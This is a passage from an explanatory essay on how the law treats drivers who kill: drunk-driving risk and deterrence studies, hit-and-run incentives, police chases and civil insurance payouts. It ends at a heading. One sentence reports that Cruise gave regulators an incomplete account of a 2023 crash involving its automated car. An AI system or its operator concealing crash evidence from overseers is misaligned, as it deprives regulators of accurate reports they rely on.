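In California and in England and Wales, prosecutors must also prove that the driver did something wrong, such as failing to yield, and that this caused the death. Ordinary carelessness is enough, and they do not have to show that alcohol caused it. In all three places, a drunk driver who could not have avoided the collision even if sober should escape the homicide offence, though not the charge of driving drunk.

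The shortcut works only if the police get a sample, which gives a drunk driver a reason to leave before they arrive. To deter drivers from refusing the test, most states punish a refusal the same way as drunk driving. In Washington State, about one driver in six refuses anyway.

Drivers seem to be convicted more often when the offence is simple to prove. The Department for Transport's *Proposed changes to penalties for motoring offences* (2026) gives a 2023 conviction rate of 96% for driving over the legal limit for alcohol or drugs, compared with 88% for other drink- and drug-driving offences. The department divided convictions by prosecutions, which the Ministry of Justice advises against, so the difference is approximate.

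But few of these easily proved convictions lead to prison. In England and Wales, most people convicted of driving under the influence receive a fine and a driving ban. So the ease of proving that a driver was drunk does not explain why judges send drunk drivers who kill to prison for years.

### How much more dangerous drunk drivers are

The number of crashes involving drunk drivers doesn't show how dangerous they are unless we also know how many drunk drivers get home safely. Researchers used to estimate that number by stopping drivers at random and asking for a breath sample, but drunk drivers had the most reason to refuse. *How Dangerous Are Drinking Drivers?* (Levitt and Porter, 2001) measures the risk using only records of fatal crashes.

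Their method depends on crashes between two cars. Suppose that one driver in five has been drinking and that drivers meet at random. Then 64% of meetings involve two sober drivers, 4% involve two who have been drinking, and 32% involve one of each. If alcohol made no difference, fatal two-car crashes would divide in the same proportions. If drinking made a driver seven times as likely to cause a fatal crash, the proportions would be about 29%, 13% and 58%.

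Levitt and Porter worked backwards from the actual proportions. Let R be the number of mixed crashes squared, divided by the number of sober-sober crashes times the number of drinking-drinking crashes. If θ is the relative risk of a drinking driver, then

R = θ + 2 + 1/θ

R is 4 if alcohol makes no difference, and about 9.1 if drinking drivers are seven times as dangerous. Researchers can calculate the risk without knowing what proportion of drivers have been drinking, because that proportion cancels out of the equation.

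Levitt and Porter applied the method to nighttime crashes in the United States between 1983 and 1993. They estimated that drivers with alcohol in their blood were seven times as likely as sober drivers to cause a fatal crash. Drivers who were legally drunk, which usually meant a BAC of .10 or more at the time, were 13 times as likely.

The assumption that drivers meet at random is not quite true, because drinking drivers tend to be on the same roads at the same times, such as near bars at closing time. This produces extra crashes between two drinking drivers, which lowers R and makes alcohol look less dangerous than it is. The figure of 13 is therefore better treated as a minimum, as Harms (2002) described it in *New study by economist Levitt determines risks of fatal crashes*, a University of Chicago news article.

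Levitt and Porter's original estimates have been hard to reproduce. Dunn and Tefft identified the causes in *Replicating the Levitt and Porter Estimates of Drunk Driving* and still recommended the method. Tefft and Dunn (2020) extended the estimates to 2017 in *The Excess Mortality Risk and Prevalence of Drinking-and-Driving in the United States*. They found that the extra risk from drinking drivers rose steadily between 1983 and 2012, while the cost they imposed on others fell. This may be because new technology made all driving safer but helped sober drivers more. Both trends reversed sharply in the last five years of the data.

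The British government's 2026 document also includes estimates from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the public body that reviews medical evidence. These are estimates of a driver's own risk of dying, so they are not directly comparable with Levitt and Porter's.

| Estimate | Driver's BAC | Outcome | Risk compared with a sober driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levitt and Porter | Any alcohol | Causing a fatal crash | 7 times |
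| Levitt and Porter | Legally drunk, usually .10 or more | Causing a fatal crash | 13 times |
| NICE | .02 to .05 | Dying in a crash | At least 3 times |
| NICE | .05 to .08 | Dying in a crash | At least 6 times |
| NICE | .08 to .10 | Dying in a crash | 11 times |

On these figures, an English driver with a BAC of .07 has at least six times the risk of a sober driver but is still under the legal limit of .08. The limit makes the offence easy to prove, although driving becomes dangerous well below it.

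Valuing a life at $3 million, Levitt and Porter also estimated that a legally drunk driver costs other people at least 30 cents for every mile driven. Police catch few drunk drivers, so each arrest would have to bring a punishment equivalent to an $8,000 fine to make drivers bear that cost. These figures imply about one arrest for every 27,000 miles driven drunk. By comparison, Hansen listed the minimum penalty for a first offence in Washington State as $865.50, a day in jail and a 90-day licence suspension.

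This calculation is a good argument for punishing drunk driving whether or not anyone gets hurt. It doesn't justify punishing a drunk driver who kills someone more severely than an equally drunk driver who gets home safely, because both imposed the same risk and the difference in outcome was luck.

The absolute risk is also small. In 2001, Levitt told HealthDay, a medical news service, that a drunk driver's chance of a fatal crash was only about one in five million per mile. A ten-mile drive home would carry a risk of about one in 500,000. Bird had likewise argued in her dissent that death is not the probable result of driving drunk. A very small risk multiplied by thirteen is still small, so murder is a strange name for the crime unless the driver did something else as well, as Watson had.

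Drunk drivers are punished more severely for the extra risk they create because they could easily have avoided it. Young drivers are also more likely to cause fatal crashes, but English judges treat immaturity as a reason for a shorter sentence.

### Whether penalties stop people from driving drunk again

If drunk driving is a choice, harsher penalties should deter some people. Comparing drivers who received harsh and mild punishments doesn't test this well, because the harshly punished drivers had usually behaved worse. Hansen avoided this problem by comparing drivers in Washington State whose BAC was just above or just below a legal threshold.

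A BAC of .08 counts as DUI there, and one above .15 brings heavier penalties. Drivers with readings of .079 and .081 are about equally drunk, and neither can control their BAC that precisely. Hansen found that drivers on either side of each threshold were similar in age, sex, race and previous breath tests, and that readings did not bunch just below the limits. Any sudden change in reoffending at a threshold was therefore probably due to the penalties.

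Of the drivers just below .08, 10.3% took or refused another breath test within four years. The rate was about two percentage points lower for drivers just above .08. Hansen calls this a 17% reduction, but the rates in his tables imply about 19%. The rate also fell at .15, by about one percentage point from 12.5%, a reduction of roughly 9%.

| | At .08 | At .15 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in average jail time | 44% | 8% |
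| Increase in average fine | 32% | 9% |
| Fall in reoffending within four years | About 2 percentage points | About 1 percentage point |

Suspended licences do not seem to explain most of this. The largest fall at .08 came between three months and a year after the test, when most of the suspensions had ended. Alcohol treatment does not explain it very well either, since courts ordered about the same amount on both sides of .15. Hansen concluded that deterrence was the main reason, though he could not completely rule out the others.

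Hansen's results cannot show whether long sentences for drivers who kill deter anybody, because all the drivers in the study had already come to the attention of the police and the extra penalties were mostly modest. The comparison also leaves out drivers who refused their first test, probably including some of the drunkest. Still, the study helps explain why punishing drunk driving makes more sense than punishing a brief lapse. Somebody who remembers the penalties from an earlier conviction can leave the car at home before going to a bar, but drivers can't decide in advance not to be distracted at a particular moment.

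### From tolerance to Mothers Against Drunk Driving

People knew that drunk driving was dangerous long before they punished it severely. The *Quarterly Journal of Inebriety* published an editorial about "motor wagons" in 1904 (Reed, 1981, *Reducing the Costs of Drinking and Driving*). When American states first set BAC limits, many chose .15, nearly twice the usual limit today. The typical limit fell to .10 by the 1980s and to .08 around 2000. Studies cited by Hansen found that the change to .08 reduced traffic deaths by up to 7.2%.

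The best-known campaign began in California in 1980, after a drunk driver killed Candace Lightner's 13-year-old daughter as she walked to a church carnival. The driver had reportedly been arrested for drunk driving four times and had left jail days before. Lightner helped found Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), and California's leaders set up a task force the same year. They soon turned the .10 presumption into a legal limit and increased the penalties, and in 1982 the governor, Jerry Brown, called the reforms the toughest in the country. Alcohol-related road deaths in the state fell by more than half over the following decades.

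MADD probably deserves some of the credit for the fall in drink-driving, but it is hard to say how much. Tefft and Dunn found that drink-driving fell significantly between 1983 and 1992 and then levelled off. That matches the early years of the campaign, but legal limits, policing and drinking habits were changing too. MADD played no comparable role in Great Britain, which had its own campaigners, yet the share of road deaths there involving a driver over the limit fell from 26% in 1979 to 15% in 1989, according to the Department for Transport.

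Some of California's judges had also changed their minds before Lightner began her campaign. In *Taylor v. Superior Court*, a civil case from 1979, the state's supreme court said that people who get drunk knowing they must drive may show a conscious disregard for others' safety. The majority in Watson's case quoted that passage. Campaigners may have had more influence on legislators, who had to decide how much punishment the conduct deserved.

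### California's weak penalties

Even after the reforms, California has some of the weakest DUI laws in the country, according to a 2025 CalMatters investigation that reviewed thousands of vehicular manslaughter and homicide cases. Unless a driver injures someone, prosecutors there generally cannot charge a felony until the fourth DUI within ten years, while in some states the second can be a felony. After a third DUI, drivers typically lose their licence for three years in California, eight in New Jersey and 15 in Nebraska, and permanently in Connecticut.

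Drunk drivers who kill someone do not always receive long sentences. In 2022, Puentis Currie Jr. drove into a homeless encampment in Sacramento and killed Masako Saenz. His licence was suspended and his blood alcohol concentration was twice the legal limit. Police recommended a more serious charge, but prosecutors charged him with manslaughter. He spent three months behind bars, then a few months with a monitoring bracelet.

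State law also classifies a DUI that causes great bodily injury, but not drunk vehicular manslaughter, as a violent felony. People convicted of violent felonies generally serve two-thirds of their sentence, while others may serve as little as a third. Prosecutors told CalMatters that a drunk driver who breaks someone's leg can therefore spend longer in prison than one who kills.

Alcohol-related road deaths in California rose by more than 50% in a decade, according to federal estimates, more than twice the rise in the rest of the country. DUI arrests fell from nearly 200,000 in 2010 to 100,000 in 2020, although the pandemic must account for some of that drop. CalMatters did not show that weak penalties caused the extra deaths, and less policing could have contributed at least as much. Levitt and Porter thought more patrols to stop erratic drivers would work better than roadblocks.

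CalMatters' *‘It’s time’: California leaders unveil biggest crackdown on drunk drivers in decades* describes ten proposals that Democratic and Republican legislators presented in February 2026. One would make vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence a violent felony. It would also expand the use of Watson advisements, which would make later murder charges easier to bring without changing the definition of murder. Another would let prosecutors charge a second DUI within ten years as a felony, while a rival proposal would set the threshold at the third. Others would lengthen licence revocations and let judges effectively ban people with serious or repeated DUIs from buying alcohol.

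The package would also require every DUI offender to install an ignition interlock, a breathalyser that prevents a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. Legislators dropped a nearly identical measure in 2025 after the Department of Motor Vehicles said it did not have the technology or money to carry it out. CalMatters expected cost to be an obstacle again, and thought heavier criminal penalties could be hard to pass in a legislature that had spent years looking for alternatives to prison.

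### Tired and texting drivers

If danger and choice justify long sentences for drunk drivers, they ought to justify them for some sober drivers too. A driver who has been awake all night may be as dangerous as one at the legal alcohol limit, and so may a driver who is writing a text message. Both usually know they are taking a risk. But to convict either of them of homicide after a fatal crash in New York, prosecutors would have to prove at least criminal negligence, which they do not have to prove against a drunk driver.

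Drunk drivers are punished more severely partly because drunkenness is easier to prove than tiredness or distraction. The police have no equivalent of a breathalyser for tiredness. Phone records can show when a driver sent a message, but investigators also need to know exactly when the crash happened, and the records may not show whether the driver was looking at the screen.

Difficulty of proof is a reason to expect fewer convictions, but it does not justify a lighter sentence once a jury is sure that the driver was texting. Legislators can also make the proof easier. In New Jersey, jurors in a vehicular homicide case may infer recklessness if the driver fell asleep, had gone more than 24 hours without sleep, or was using a hand-held phone. Prosecutors still have to prove one of these facts, but they can then more easily prove the driver's state of mind.

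Another reply is that drinking before driving is a clearer choice. Tiredness comes on gradually, and people have to get home from night shifts, whereas hardly anyone needs to drink before driving. This seems a fair reason to be more lenient with a nurse who falls asleep on the way home, but it does little to excuse someone who types a message at 60 miles per hour and is sober enough to know the danger. England's sentencing guideline already treats prolonged phone use as seriously as racing.

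Social attitudes probably explain much of the remaining difference in punishment. Most jurors have driven when tired and many have looked at a phone while driving, so they can easily imagine being the defendant. Jurors in the 1950s may have felt the same about driving home from the pub. Their sympathy explains why they were lenient, but it is a poor reason to punish two equally dangerous and deliberate acts differently. Anyone who thinks texting at the wheel can be as bad as drunk driving should want either longer sentences for texting drivers who kill or shorter ones for drunk drivers who kill.

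## Why fleeing drivers are punished, and how often

A driver can flee by leaving the scene of a crash or by refusing to stop for the police. A police chase usually comes before the crash and may well cause it, so prosecutors can use the chase as evidence of recklessness or even murder. Leaving the scene cannot have caused the crash, because it happens afterward. Both are deliberate, which is largely why courts treat drivers who flee so differently from drivers who crash after glancing away from the road.

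### What drivers must do after a crash

American states require drivers to stop and identify themselves after a crash that hurts somebody. California also requires drivers to give reasonable help, which includes taking an injured person to a doctor, or arranging transport, if the person clearly needs treatment or asks for it.

In Great Britain, drivers must stop if they are in a collision that injures somebody else or damages another vehicle, an animal or other property. They must give their details, and the Department for Transport says any report to the police must come within 24 hours. British law does not require them to help the injured person.

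Drivers are guilty of fleeing only if they knew about the crash. Since 1965, California prosecutors have had to prove that the driver knew somebody was hurt, or knew that the crash was serious enough to make an injury likely. English judges ruled similarly in 1948 that a driver cannot be guilty of failing to report a collision he did not know about. The lorry driver in that case had not heard his trailer hit a parked car because his vehicle was so noisy. Drivers therefore often say they thought they had hit a deer or a kerb, and jurors have to decide whether to believe them, given evidence such as a broken windscreen.

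A driver who leaves the scene commits this crime even if they were not to blame for the crash. This harsh rule is easier to understand when the victim is unconscious on an empty road, because the driver may be the only person who knows the victim is there.

Drivers have argued that the duty to identify themselves forces them to help convict themselves. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument in *California v. Byers* in 1971, by five votes to four. Drivers must stop and say who they are, but they do not have to admit that they did anything wrong.

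### The reasons for punishing drivers who leave

The most obvious reason to punish drivers for fleeing is that the victim may die without help. *Hit-and-Run or Hit-and-Stay?* (French and Gumus, 2024) cites research that 60% to 70% of traffic deaths occur within an hour of the crash, and an estimate that cutting emergency response times by ten minutes can reduce the probability of death by as much as a third. Many of those who die in the first hour would have died even with prompt help, so these figures do not show how many hit-and-run victims could have survived. Prosecutors do not normally have to prove that leaving made the victim's injuries worse.

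Leaving the scene also destroys evidence, especially of drinking. In 2012 a driver killed Aaron Cohen, a cyclist in Miami, drove away and turned himself in 17 hours later. Police found evidence that he had been drinking before the crash, but it was too late for a reliable alcohol test. A company that operates automated cars can also withhold evidence, as Cruise did when it gave regulators an incomplete account of a 2023 crash.

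The third reason is that leaving, like driving drunk, is a choice. The driver knows that something serious has happened and decides to go. Shock and panic can explain some of these decisions, and a driver who comes back after five minutes is less to blame than one who hides the car. But even a panicking driver usually has time to reconsider and call for help.

### How often drivers leave

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Understanding the Increase in Fatal Hit-and-Run Crashes*, published in March 2026, uses federal crash records from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, American police recorded about 919,000 crashes in which a driver left the scene, 15% of all the crashes they recorded. These crashes injured about 243,000 people and killed 2,872.

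| Victims in 2023 | Deaths in hit-and-run crashes | Share of all deaths in that group |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 1,818 | 24.9% |
| Cyclists | 274 | 23.5% |
| Motorcyclists | 234 | 3.7% |
| People in vehicles | 481 | 1.9% |
| All road users | 2,872 | 7.0% |

Hit-and-run deaths made up between 3.4% and 4.4% of all US road deaths from the early 1980s until 2010. The share has since risen to 7%, the highest on record, although the number of hit-and-run deaths was slightly higher in 2022, at 2,972.

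The share may be low among people in vehicles partly because a crash violent enough to kill someone inside a car often leaves the other car unable to drive away. A car that has hit a pedestrian can usually still be driven.

Drivers leave the scene most often at night. Between 11pm and 3am, about 34% of pedestrian deaths were in hit-and-run crashes, compared with 11% between 11am and 3pm. It is easier to get away unseen in the dark, and more drivers are drunk at night. Some may also be telling the truth when they say they did not know what they had hit.

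Poorer and otherwise disadvantaged places have far more hit-and-run deaths. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety divided the population into fifths by how socially vulnerable their neighbourhoods were, a measure based on census data. Over the seven years, 7,943 of these deaths occurred in the most vulnerable fifth and 1,203 in the least vulnerable.

### How many drivers are identified

The federal records contain information about only 47% of the drivers who left fatal crashes between 2017 and 2023, or roughly 8,200 drivers. They have none about the other 9,200 or so, in many cases probably because police never caught them. The 47% is an approximate identification rate, because police may have found some of the drivers whose information is missing.

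About two in five of the known drivers lacked a valid licence. About 17% were unlicensed, 17.5% had a suspended or revoked licence, and about 3% had an expired or cancelled one. Nearly four in five of the known drivers were men, and about 70% lived within ten miles of the crash. More than half were driving a vehicle they did not own, though few of the vehicles were stolen.

Drivers who got away may be quite different from those who were caught. Someone who lives far from the crash is probably harder to find, while someone who borrowed a relative's car may be easier because the relative can call the police. A 2012 study by MacLeod and colleagues found that police were more likely to identify a driver who had killed a child, or whose crash happened in daylight or in a rural area. Cameras and number plate readers have spread since then, so the pattern may have changed.

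The records are even less useful for finding out how many of these drivers were drunk. Only 11% of hit-and-run drivers had an alcohol test result on record, and the records do not show how long after the crash police tested them. A 2005 study found that hit-and-run drivers whom police caught soon after the crash were much more likely to be drunk than drivers who had stayed. This suggests that drivers who flee are more often drunk, but the ones police catch quickly may be the drunkest.

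Finding a suspect does not guarantee a conviction. Prosecutors must still prove that the suspect was driving and knew about the crash. Proving who was driving can be difficult when several people use the same car.

### Whether it pays to leave

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drunk driver has just hit and killed a pedestrian. If he stays, he will certainly be convicted of a drunk-driving homicide and spend six years in prison. If he leaves, he has a 50% chance of being caught. If he is caught, nobody will be able to prove he was drunk, so he will get three years for leaving the scene.

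His expected sentence is six years if he stays and 1.5 years if he leaves (half of three). To remove the advantage, the penalty for leaving would have to be 12 years, because half of 12 is six. In general, if T is the sentence for staying and p is the probability of being caught after leaving, the penalty for leaving has to be at least

T / p

| Chance of being caught | Penalty needed to match six certain years |
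|---|---|
| 25% | 24 years |
| 47% | About 12.8 years |
| 50% | 12 years |
| 75% | 8 years |
| 100% | 6 years |

This assumes that the driver cares only about his average prison sentence. It ignores fines, civil claims, his conscience and the possibility that the victim is still alive. It also assumes that the police could never prove he was drunk. If they could prove it for a third of the drivers they caught, and those drivers received both sentences, the average sentence after being caught would be five years. The expected sentence for leaving would then be 2.5 years, which is still much less than six.

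By contrast, a sober driver with a valid licence who stays seldom faces a serious criminal charge, so leaving raises the expected sentence from about zero to 1.5 years. Leaving makes sense only for someone with something else to hide, such as alcohol, a suspended licence or an arrest warrant. The number of unlicensed drivers among the fleeing drivers who were identified fits this explanation.

Legislators have tried to close the gap between the sentences for leaving a fatal crash and for killing someone while driving drunk. In 2013, Texas raised its maximum for leaving a fatal crash from ten years to 20, the same as its maximum for a drunk-driving death. Pennsylvania raised its minimum from one year to three in 2014, to match its minimum for a drunk-driving homicide, after a hit-and-run driver killed five-year-old Kevin Miller. New York still has a gap for the most serious drunk-driving deaths.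 A driver with a BAC of .18 who kills someone faces up to 15 years, but only seven for leaving the scene if prosecutors never prove the driver was drunk.

Equal penalties do not remove the incentive to flee unless the police catch everyone. In the example, a six-year sentence for leaving would still average three years. A 12-year sentence would remove the advantage, but it would also apply to a sober driver who panicked after a crash that was not their fault. Legislators could reserve the longer term for drunk drivers, as Florida did in 2014 when it doubled the minimum sentence to four years for a drunk driver who leaves a fatal crash. Prosecutors must then prove that the driver was drunk, which is hard to do when the driver has left the scene.

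Catching more drivers avoids this problem. California, Colorado and Maryland issue public alerts describing the vehicle after serious hit-and-runs, and some cars automatically notify the emergency services after a crash. Little research has examined whether such measures work. Another approach is to remove reasons for leaving, such as not having a licence. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety cites a 2017 study which found that California reduced hit-and-runs by letting unauthorised immigrants obtain driving licences.

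Drivers have only seconds to decide whether to flee, and few can know the exact penalties or their chances of being caught. Drunk drivers are also less able to compare probabilities. Some drivers still respond to the risk of punishment. Hopkins and Chivers interviewed British hit-and-run drivers in 2019 and found that some had left because they knew they could face a drink-driving charge. In Japan, drivers with passengers were more likely to stay than those who were alone, perhaps because a passenger is a witness. Japanese drivers were also more likely to leave if they thought the victim was dead or badly hurt. That might be a rational response to a heavier charge, but fear would have the same effect.

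### Stricter alcohol limits and hit-and-run deaths

If drunk drivers flee to avoid punishment, stricter drunk-driving laws could cause more of them to flee. French and Gumus tested this by studying what happened when American states lowered their blood alcohol limit to .08, usually from .10. No state had the .08 limit in 1982, and every state had it by 2004.

The study used annual death counts from all 50 states between 1982 and 2008. Its statistical model compared each state's deaths before and after the change, allowing for national trends, steady trends within each state, and other laws such as seat belt requirements. The lower limit was associated with an 8.3% increase in hit-and-run deaths, or about 2.5 more deaths per state each year and just over 120 nationwide. The study found no effect on other road deaths.

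They also found no significant effect on total deaths, which contradicts some earlier research that credited the .08 limit with saving lives. Several newer studies have also found little or no benefit.

Hit-and-run deaths increased most in cities and at weekends, when one would expect more drunk drivers. They also increased during the day, which is harder to explain. The estimates barely changed when French and Gumus used different statistical models or measured deaths against miles driven instead of population.

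The evidence for cause and effect is fairly good, because most states changed their limit to avoid losing federal highway money, and probably not in response to a rise in local hit-and-runs. The 32 states that changed under federal pressure accounted for the result, while the 18 that had changed earlier showed no clear effect. But a national crackdown on drunk driving began in 2003, around the same time as many of the later changes. More police patrols could have frightened drivers into leaving, whatever the legal limit was.

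French and Gumus could not observe whether the drivers who left were drunk, and they had no reliable data on how each state punished hit-and-runs. The explanation that drivers left to avoid a drunk-driving charge is therefore plausible but unproven. Even if it is right, states could keep the lower limit and make leaving less attractive.

### Britain's six-month maximum

Not all countries allow long sentences for leaving the scene. In Great Britain, the maximum for failing to stop and report is six months in prison, whether the driver dented a parked car or left somebody dying. Courts can also impose a fine of up to £5,000, five to ten penalty points, or a driving ban of six to 12 months. There were 2,265 convictions in 2023, and the Department for Transport says most followed minor damage or injuries.

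The low maximum sentence matters less when prosecutors can prove bad driving, because causing death by careless or dangerous driving has a much higher maximum. If drivers take active steps to avoid detection, prosecutors may also be able to charge them with perverting the course of justice, which has a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

The difficulty comes when the evidence of how the driver behaved is gone. Cycling UK's *Respond to the motoring offences consultation* describes a driver named Shilling, who admitted failing to stop after a collision that killed a man named Ryan. Shilling received a four-month suspended sentence, a 12-month driving ban and an evening curfew. Ryan's father said that this was "a life taken away, not a broken wing mirror".

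In 2020, two mothers whose sons had died in separate hit-and-runs nine months apart started a petition for longer sentences. It collected 104,324 signatures, according to Streetguide's *Parliamentary Debate*.

In January 2026 the government began consulting on whether to raise the maximum penalties and create a new offence. The offence would apply to drivers who leave when they could reasonably be assumed to have known that somebody had died or been seriously injured, so it could cover a driver who did not realise how bad the crash was.

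Prosecutors currently have six months from the crash to charge a driver with failing to stop. In the consultation, the government also suggested allowing 18 months for crashes involving death or serious injury. It knows of a driver who killed someone and avoided prosecution because the six months had run out.

The Department for Transport closed the consultation on 11 May 2026 and promised a summary of responses within three months. It missed that deadline, and on 26 November the government was still preparing its response, according to Road Safety GB's *RAC urges Government to introduce alcolocks for repeat drink-drive offenders*. The six-month maximum therefore remains.

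### When a police chase ends in a death

The federal Bureau of Justice Statistics counted more than 7,000 deaths in crashes linked to police chases in the United States between 1996 and 2015, an average of about 355 a year. Roughly two-thirds of the dead were in the fleeing vehicle, and most of the others were not involved in the chase.

Refusing to stop is an offence even if nobody is hurt, but the penalties vary widely. In England and Wales, failing to stop for the police carries only a fine, though the 2026 consultation proposed adding five to ten penalty points. In New York, a driver who flees the police at high speed or recklessly and causes a death can get up to seven years in prison for fleeing alone. In California, the maximum is ten years.

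A chase also makes a homicide charge easier to prove. After an ordinary crash, prosecutors often struggle to show that the driver was aware of the risk. A driver who hears a siren, accelerates and runs three red lights has plainly decided to keep taking risks, and a long chase gives jurors many such decisions to consider.

To convict a fleeing driver of murder in California, prosecutors generally have to prove malice. In *People v. Howard* (2005), a driver in a stolen SUV fled from the California Highway Patrol, ran a red light and killed a woman in another car. Prosecutors had relied on the felony murder rule, under which a death caused during certain dangerous crimes is murder even without proof of malice. The California Supreme Court held that the rule did not apply, because a driver could commit the offence of fleeing the police without doing anything especially dangerous. But it added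 that jurors could still convict a driver of murder after a high-speed chase if they found malice.

New York's judges have been more reluctant to treat such deaths as murder. In *People v. Prindle* (2011), a man who had stolen snowplough blades killed another motorist while fleeing the police through Rochester. In *People v. Maldonado* (2014), a driver fleeing in a stolen car killed a pedestrian in Brooklyn. Jurors convicted both drivers of depraved indifference murder, but the Court of Appeals reduced both convictions to second-degree manslaughter. Maldonado had swerved to avoid other vehicles, which the judges took as a sign that he was not wholly indifferent to whether people died.

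Robert Watson's late braking counted towards murder in California, but Maldonado's swerving counted against it in New York, where depraved indifference requires the driver not to care at all about the result. Most fleeing drivers want to get away without hitting anyone, so they are more likely to meet California's definition of murder than New York's.

English prosecutors must prove intent for murder, even after a chase. In 2019, three teenagers fleeing police in Berkshire dragged PC Andrew Harper to his death behind their car after his feet caught in a trailing strap. The driver admitted manslaughter but denied knowing Harper was there. Jurors acquitted all three of murder and convicted the two passengers of manslaughter, and the judge sentenced the driver to 16 years.

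## Civil liability: who pays, and how much

Sober but careless drivers, whom criminal courts mostly leave alone, can still face civil claims. They seldom pay much themselves, because their insurers pay for them. But insurers normally pay only up to the policy limit, which in the United States can be a tiny fraction of what the victim's family has lost.

### From the crash to a payment

In the crosswalk case, the pedestrian's family has to prove four things. The first is that the driver owed the pedestrian a duty of care, which is rarely disputed because drivers owe one to everyone around them on the road. The second is that the driver breached that duty, here by failing to look. The third is that the breach caused the death. It would not have if the pedestrian had stepped out too late for any driver to stop. The fourth is that the death caused losses a court can value in money, such as medical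 bills, funeral costs and the income the victim would have brought home.

Lost income is often the largest part of a claim over a death, so the relatives of a young parent with a good salary can usually claim much more than the relatives of a pensioner. New York law has traditionally widened this gap by letting relatives claim for financial losses but not for grief. In England, certain close relatives can also claim a modest fixed sum for bereavement.

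Families receive less if the victim was partly to blame. If jurors in New York or California value the losses at $2 million and decide that the victim was 20% responsible, the driver owes $1.6 million. English judges make similar deductions. In a few US states, such as Virginia and Alabama, the family can receive nothing if any carelessness by the victim contributed to the crash.

The family's lawyer normally contacts the driver's insurer before going to court. An adjuster, who investigates claims for the insurer, reads the police report, speaks to witnesses, checks medical and employment records and estimates what the claim is worth. The insurer also hires and pays the driver's lawyer. If the two sides agree on a figure, the insurer pays it and the family gives up the right to sue, so the driver may never have to appear in court.

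Most claims that do reach a court also settle. The federal Bureau of Justice Statistics found that about three-quarters of injury and damage cases in the country's 75 largest counties ended in a settlement in 1992, and about 3% ended in a trial. Those figures are old, and only about 60% of the cases came from road crashes.

Payments are usually modest because most injuries are minor. The average payment for an American injury claim was between $20,000 and $30,000 in the early 2020s, according to insurance industry figures. The same federal bureau found that the median award was about $15,000 in car crash trials that claimants won in 2005. Neither figure is a good guide to what families receive after a death.

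The family does not keep the whole payment. American injury lawyers commonly take about a third, and other insurers may want their money back. *Blood Money, New Money, and the Moral Economy of Tort Law*, by the law professor Tom Baker (2001), describes cases in which the victim was hurt at work and the employer's insurer has already paid medical bills and wages. By Connecticut statute, that insurer should get all its money back before the victim receives anything. But lawyers told Baker that the insurer, lawyer and client often split a small settlement roughly three ways. In one lawyer's example, a client who had already received $100,000 in benefits is offered $50,000. The insurer would get $15,000, the lawyer $15,000 and the client $20,000.

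### How much insurance drivers carry

Drivers must have liability insurance in every American state except New Hampshire, but the required minimum is small. New York requires $50,000 of coverage for one person's death and $25,000 for one person's injury. California requires $30,000 for either, up from $15,000 before January 2025.

According to the Insurance Research Council's *Uninsured and Underinsured Motorists*, 15.4% of American drivers were uninsured in 2023, ranging from 5.7% in Maine to 28.2% in Mississippi. Another 18% were underinsured, meaning that the injuries they caused cost more than their policy's limit. Together, these groups made up one in three drivers, up from fewer than one in four in 2017. Part of the increase is due to more expensive injuries, which can leave a driver underinsured even if their policy hasn't changed.

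Cost is an obvious reason for driving without insurance. OPB's *Why car insurance costs have soared* (2025) reports a survey in which more than a third of drivers said they had driven uninsured at some point.

In Great Britain, compulsory insurance has no upper limit for death or injury. If the driver is uninsured or can't be traced, the family can claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund. The shortfalls in the next example are therefore mainly an American problem.

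### Who pays for a $2 million death

Suppose the pedestrian's death caused $2 million in losses and the driver was entirely to blame. The driver rents a flat, has almost no savings and carries New York's minimum policy of $50,000. The insurer pays the $50,000, which is 2.5% of the loss. The family could sue for the other $1.95 million and win, but the driver could not pay it.

The family receives more if the victim had underinsured-motorist cover, which people buy to protect themselves against drivers with too little insurance. It usually covers policyholders and members of their household even when they are on foot. If the victim had $500,000 of cover, the victim's insurer would normally deduct the $50,000 that the driver's insurer had paid and pay $450,000, so the family would receive $500,000 in total. Connecticut drivers can buy a version without the deduction, which would bring the total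 to $550,000, but Baker's lawyers said that few people do.

Now suppose the driver was an employee delivering parcels for a company. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the company has a $1 million policy and enough money of its own, it can pay the family in full.

| Who was driving | Driver's or company's insurer | Victim's own insurer | Defendant's own money | Left unpaid |
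|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual; victim has no underinsured-motorist cover | $50,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,950,000 |
| Individual; victim has $500,000 of cover | $50,000 | $450,000 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| Company employee | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The driver made the same mistake each time, but the family received anything from $50,000 to $2 million, before legal fees. If the pedestrian had been 20% to blame, the company would pay $400,000 less. The individual driver's insurer would still pay $50,000, because the reduced damages of $1.6 million would still be far above the policy limit.

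Some companies must also carry insurance that pays when another driver at fault has too little insurance or none. In New York State outside New York City, ride-hail companies such as Uber need $1.25 million of this uninsured- and underinsured-motorist cover while a driver is working, according to BRG's *Analysis of the Economic Effects of NY Statute VTL Article 44-B* (2026). If a driver with minimum insurance hits an Uber and kills a passenger, the passenger's family may therefore have a much larger claim than the family of a pedestrian killed by the same driver.

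An insurer may also have to pay more than the policy limit if it mishandles a settlement offer. American insurers generally have a duty to accept a reasonable offer to settle within the limit. If the family offers to take the $50,000, and the insurer unreasonably refuses and then loses at trial, the insurer may have to pay the full $2 million. Some claimants' lawyers therefore set the insurer a short deadline and hope it will refuse. One told Baker that he practically dared insurers not to offer the limit.

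None of this costs the careless individual much. If the driver's premium was $2,000 a year and rises by 40% for three years, the crash costs the driver an extra $2,400, or about 0.12% of the family's loss. (These premiums are invented. Real increases vary a lot, and some insurers refuse to renew the policy.)

Brad Templeton argues in *Anatomy of a Robocar Accident* that disputes over who is liable matter less than people think, because drivers as a group pay for crashes through premiums or the price of cars. This fairly describes the money that insurers and companies pay, but it leaves out the $1.95 million in the first row of the table, which the victim's family loses.

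Templeton expected companies whose automated cars were at fault to offer reasonable settlements quickly, because the cars' recordings would leave little to dispute. He also explained why a company might pay more than a person for the same crash. A company has more money to pursue, and jurors angry about how it designed or tested the software may add punitive damages. A Florida jury did so in a 2025 case against Tesla over a fatal crash involving driver assistance.

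### "Blood money"

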